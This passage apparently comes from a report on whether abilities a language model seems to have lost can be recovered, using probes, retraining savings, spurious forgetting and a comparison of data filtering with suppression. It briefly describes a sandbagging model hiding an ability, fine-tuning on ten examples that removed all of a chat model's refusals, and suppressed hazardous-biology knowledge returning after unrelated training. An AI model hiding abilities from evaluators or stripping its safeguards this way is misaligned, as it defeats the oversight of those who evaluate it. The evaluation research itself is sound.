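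The probes' results do not establish that the models had computed the answers but could not output them. The probes were trained on 1,600 labelled examples, while the models were given only four. With that many examples, a probe can learn the task itself and use the model's internal activity only as a detailed record of the request.

Choo and colleagues tested how much of the gap could come from the labelled examples by training classifiers on only the text of the requests, using the same 1,600 examples. These classifiers were right 83–86% of the time. For Llama, about 18 points of the 26-point gap could therefore come from the labelled examples rather than from anything the model had worked out. The remaining 8 points are better evidence of information inside the model. The gap was largest on whether a request needs outside information. That is partly a matter of convention, so the model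 may sometimes have applied a reasonable rule that differed from the researchers'.

Another control uses requests with misleading wording. For example, a request might mention a report called "Current Stock" but also give the number of cables in it, so answering requires no lookup. On 220 such requests, the probes for Llama got all three labels right 60% of the time, compared with 36–39% for the text classifiers. The probes therefore used more than the surface wording, but their drop from 94% suggests they partly relied on it.

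Even a well-controlled probe shows only that the information is present. Choo and colleagues did not test whether the models use it to choose tools. To find out, an evaluator would have to change the models' internal activity and see whether their tool choices change too.

Another control is to apply the same kind of probe to a model that never had the ability. Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026), in *Lost but not erased*, did this with speech recognition models that switched languages early in training, as internationally adopted children do. Probes identified German speech sounds better in the early layers of models that had learned German and then only French than in those of models that had learned only French. Models that had learned English before French had a smaller advantage, so part of the effect came from early experience with a related language and part from German itself.

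### Retraining savings

A probe can show that German left a trace, but not whether the trace is of any use. Retraining can. The psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus found in 1885 that people relearn forgotten material faster than they first learned it, an effect known as savings. For a model, savings can be defined as

savings = (N₀ − N₁) / N₀

where N₁ is the amount of training the model needs to reach a chosen score, and N₀ is the amount needed by a matched model that never had the ability. Savings of 1 mean that the ability returns without any training. Savings of 0 mean that the model's history gives it no advantage, and a negative value means that the model relearns more slowly than the matched model learns.

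Suppose a model once wrote good queries in a rare database language but now fails almost every time. After 300 training examples, it gets back to 80% on new problems. A model with the same history, except that it never saw this language, needs 1,000 examples to reach that level. Savings are (1,000 − 300)/1,000, or 0.70. If the evaluator had instead compared it with a model that had never seen any programming and needed 3,000 examples, savings would have been 0.90, but 2,000 of the 2,700 examples saved would reflect general programming skill.

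Zhou (2026), in *Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning*, controlled for this kind of familiarity using 576 invented facts, such as "the element of Myrorak is zoridium". A small language model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, learned some facts correctly, saw the names and answers of others just as often but never together, and learned wrong answers for a third group. It then trained on about 3,000 new facts, which made it partly forget the old ones.

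The model needed about 0.69 fewer training steps to relearn facts it had once known than to learn facts whose name and answer it had only seen separately. New facts took 3.7 to 4.0 steps, so earlier learning saved about 18% of the steps a new fact required. Learning a wrong answer gave no detectable advantage, which suggests that the savings came from the facts themselves rather than from practice with the question.

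The forgetting was only partial, so the once-known facts also had a head start. Zhou measured each fact's progress from its own starting point, and the effect remained after further adjustment for the head start. Invented facts may also behave differently from real ones. According to *Are We Really Measuring Forgetting?* (2026), attempts to remove knowledge from two image-and-text models erased facts added by fine-tuning much faster than facts from pretraining.

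Plantinga and colleagues tested savings after a more complete loss. After the models switched from German to French training, their accuracy on German fell to 25.9%, about the same as when the researchers shuffled the audio to remove any useful information. But when trained on German again, the models reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than French-only models, and in 12.8% fewer than models that had started with English. The advantage depended most on the earliest layers, since it shrank most when the researchers exchanged those layers with those of French-only models.

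Savings of 14% also mean that the models had to repeat 86% of the work. They had probably lost most of their German but kept some low-level sound features. A positive result therefore does not show that the whole ability is still in the weights, so evaluators should report the size of any savings.

### Forgetting that reverses

In other cases, a model keeps nearly all its knowledge even though its performance collapses. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, pretrained a model on biographies of 100,000 invented people and taught it to answer questions about them. They then trained it on questions about 20,000 new people. Within 150 training steps, accuracy on the old questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10%.

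To see whether the model still had the old facts, Zheng and colleagues trained it for one pass on half of the old questions and tested it on the other half. Accuracy on the untrained half returned to nearly 100% if they did this within the first 150 steps of training on the new people, and to 96% if they did it at the end. Questions about one person cannot teach a model where another was born, so the facts must have survived. The model had lost the link between those facts and this type of question, which the researchers call task alignment. They call such a drop in performance spurious forgetting.

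They also report that fine-tuning on ten examples took LLaMA-2-7B-Chat from refusing every harmful request in a test to refusing none, and that ten examples of refusals brought the refusal rate back to about 99%. The recovery is weaker evidence that the original safety training had survived, because refusing is a simple behaviour that ten examples might also teach to a model that never had such training.

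Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, found that a model can regain old knowledge without being retrained on it. They pretrained a model on facts about invented people, such as their home cities, with answers drawn from two separate lists. They then trained it on facts about new people, with answers drawn only from the second list. Recall of the facts with answers from the first list collapsed, partly recovered as training on the new people continued, and then slowly declined.

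The collapse happens because the model can improve quickly on the new people by favouring the second list for everybody. Once it has learned the new people individually, this general preference gets in the way, and further training reverses it. To separate the general shift from damage to particular facts, Palit and colleagues split the change in the model's scores for each old fact a into two parts:

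zₐ(t) − zₐ(0) = c(t) + vₐ(t)

where z stands for the scores of the possible next tokens, t is the point in training, c is the average change across old facts of the same type and vₐ is the change specific to that fact. When they subtracted c, the collapse disappeared and only the slow decline remained. So the collapse was a loss of access, while the decline was a real loss of individual facts.

In OLMo 2, a pretrained language model with a billion parameters, old facts came back by themselves when the new facts were about invented people with randomly chosen employers and cities, but not when the new facts were about real products. This is probably because the type of product gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the general shift stays useful. Removing a single direction from each weight update restored most of the old facts in the product case too, while removing a random direction of the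 same size had no effect.

### Suppressed knowledge and absent knowledge

Developers who want a model to lack certain knowledge can suppress it after training or leave it out of the training data. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, compared these approaches on models with 6.9 billion parameters. They filtered text about hazardous biology out of the training data for some models, and used circuit breaking to suppress the knowledge in a model trained on the unfiltered data. They tested for the remaining knowledge with questions about related but harmless biology. They removed questions that models could answer from the options alone, because always picking the longest option scored 46% on the original test.

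Both approaches worked about equally well at first. But suppression quickly wore off when the researchers continued training on unrelated encyclopedia articles. Those articles could not have taught the model the missing biology, so the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The filtered models did not improve under the same training. They also resisted up to 10,000 steps of training on relevant text, about 300 million tokens, which is more than ten times what existing suppression methods could withstand.

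However, the filtered models did well when the researchers supplied a passage containing the answer. They lacked the facts but could still understand and use them when given them. An evaluator who tests such a model without reference material will underestimate what it could do with a search tool.

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, later combined the approaches, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. They filtered medical text out of the pretraining data and periodically trained the model to do worse on some of the removed documents. At one billion parameters, a model trained with filtering alone needed 0.10 million tokens of medical text to predict such text as well as an unfiltered model. Adding this suppression training after pretraining raised the amount to 0.15 million tokens, and adding it throughout pretraining raised it to 2.09 million, about 20 times the amount with filtering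 alone.

Compared with the filtered model, the model suppressed throughout pretraining has savings of about −19, meaning it learned medicine more slowly. Neither model had learned medicine normally, so the slower one did not start with less medical knowledge in any ordinary sense. The added training made medicine harder for it to learn. Slow recovery therefore does not show that an ability is absent, because something may be blocking it.

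The filtered models also appear to relearn much faster in this study than in the one by O'Brien and colleagues. This may be partly because Glarou and Jaggi measured how well the models predicted medical text, and a model can probably pick up the style of such text long before it learns much medicine. Savings depend on the target score as well as on the model. Answering new questions is a better target for testing an ability.

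### From test results to a reading

The table shows how to interpret common combinations of results. These interpretations apply when the evaluator has tried several forms of the request, allowed plenty of computation, and compared the model's retraining with that of a matched model that never had the ability. "Hard to reach" means the ability is mostly intact but prompting does not bring it out.

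| Direct request | Internal readout | Retraining savings | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Succeeds reliably | Not needed | Not needed | Dormant |
| Fails until the evaluator supplies an opening or more time to reason | Not needed | Not needed | Dormant, if the help does not contain the answer |
| Fails | Any result | Large | Hard to reach |
| Fails | Better than in the matched model | Small but clearly above zero | Mostly lost, with traces remaining |
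| Fails | No better than in the matched model | Close to zero, with a narrow margin of error | Lost, as far as this budget can show |
| Fails | Better than the model's answers, but no better than a text classifier | Not measured | Undetermined at this budget |
| Fails | Any result | Uncertain, or no matched model available | Undetermined at this budget |
| Fails | Any result | Negative | Undetermined at this budget; something may be blocking recovery |

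No agreed threshold separates large savings from small ones. The savings of 14% and 18% in the experiments above are clearly small. If a sandbagging model recovered after one demonstration and a matched model needed hundreds of demonstrations, the savings would be close to 100%.

A conclusion that an ability is lost is always provisional, because a retraining test covers only the methods and amount of training that someone tried. In OLMo 2, continued training on real products never brought the old facts back, and an evaluator who had stopped there would have wrongly concluded that the facts were gone. Sampling error can also leave the result unclear. A 95% interval for savings that runs from −10% to 20%, for example, is compatible with both no savings and the 14% that Plantinga and colleagues found.

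More retraining does not settle the question either, because almost any model can learn the ability afresh from enough examples. Comparing the model's speed of recovery with the matched model's is informative, but an untried method might recover the ability faster.

If a developer's training records show that the relevant text was never in the training data, an evaluator has less reason to expect a hidden ability. But Glarou and Jaggi point out that a model can learn about a subject from text that a filter leaves in. Evaluators who fail to recover an ability should therefore report what they tried and for how long, for example "no recovery after 10,000 steps of training on relevant text", and acknowledge that a different method might recover it.
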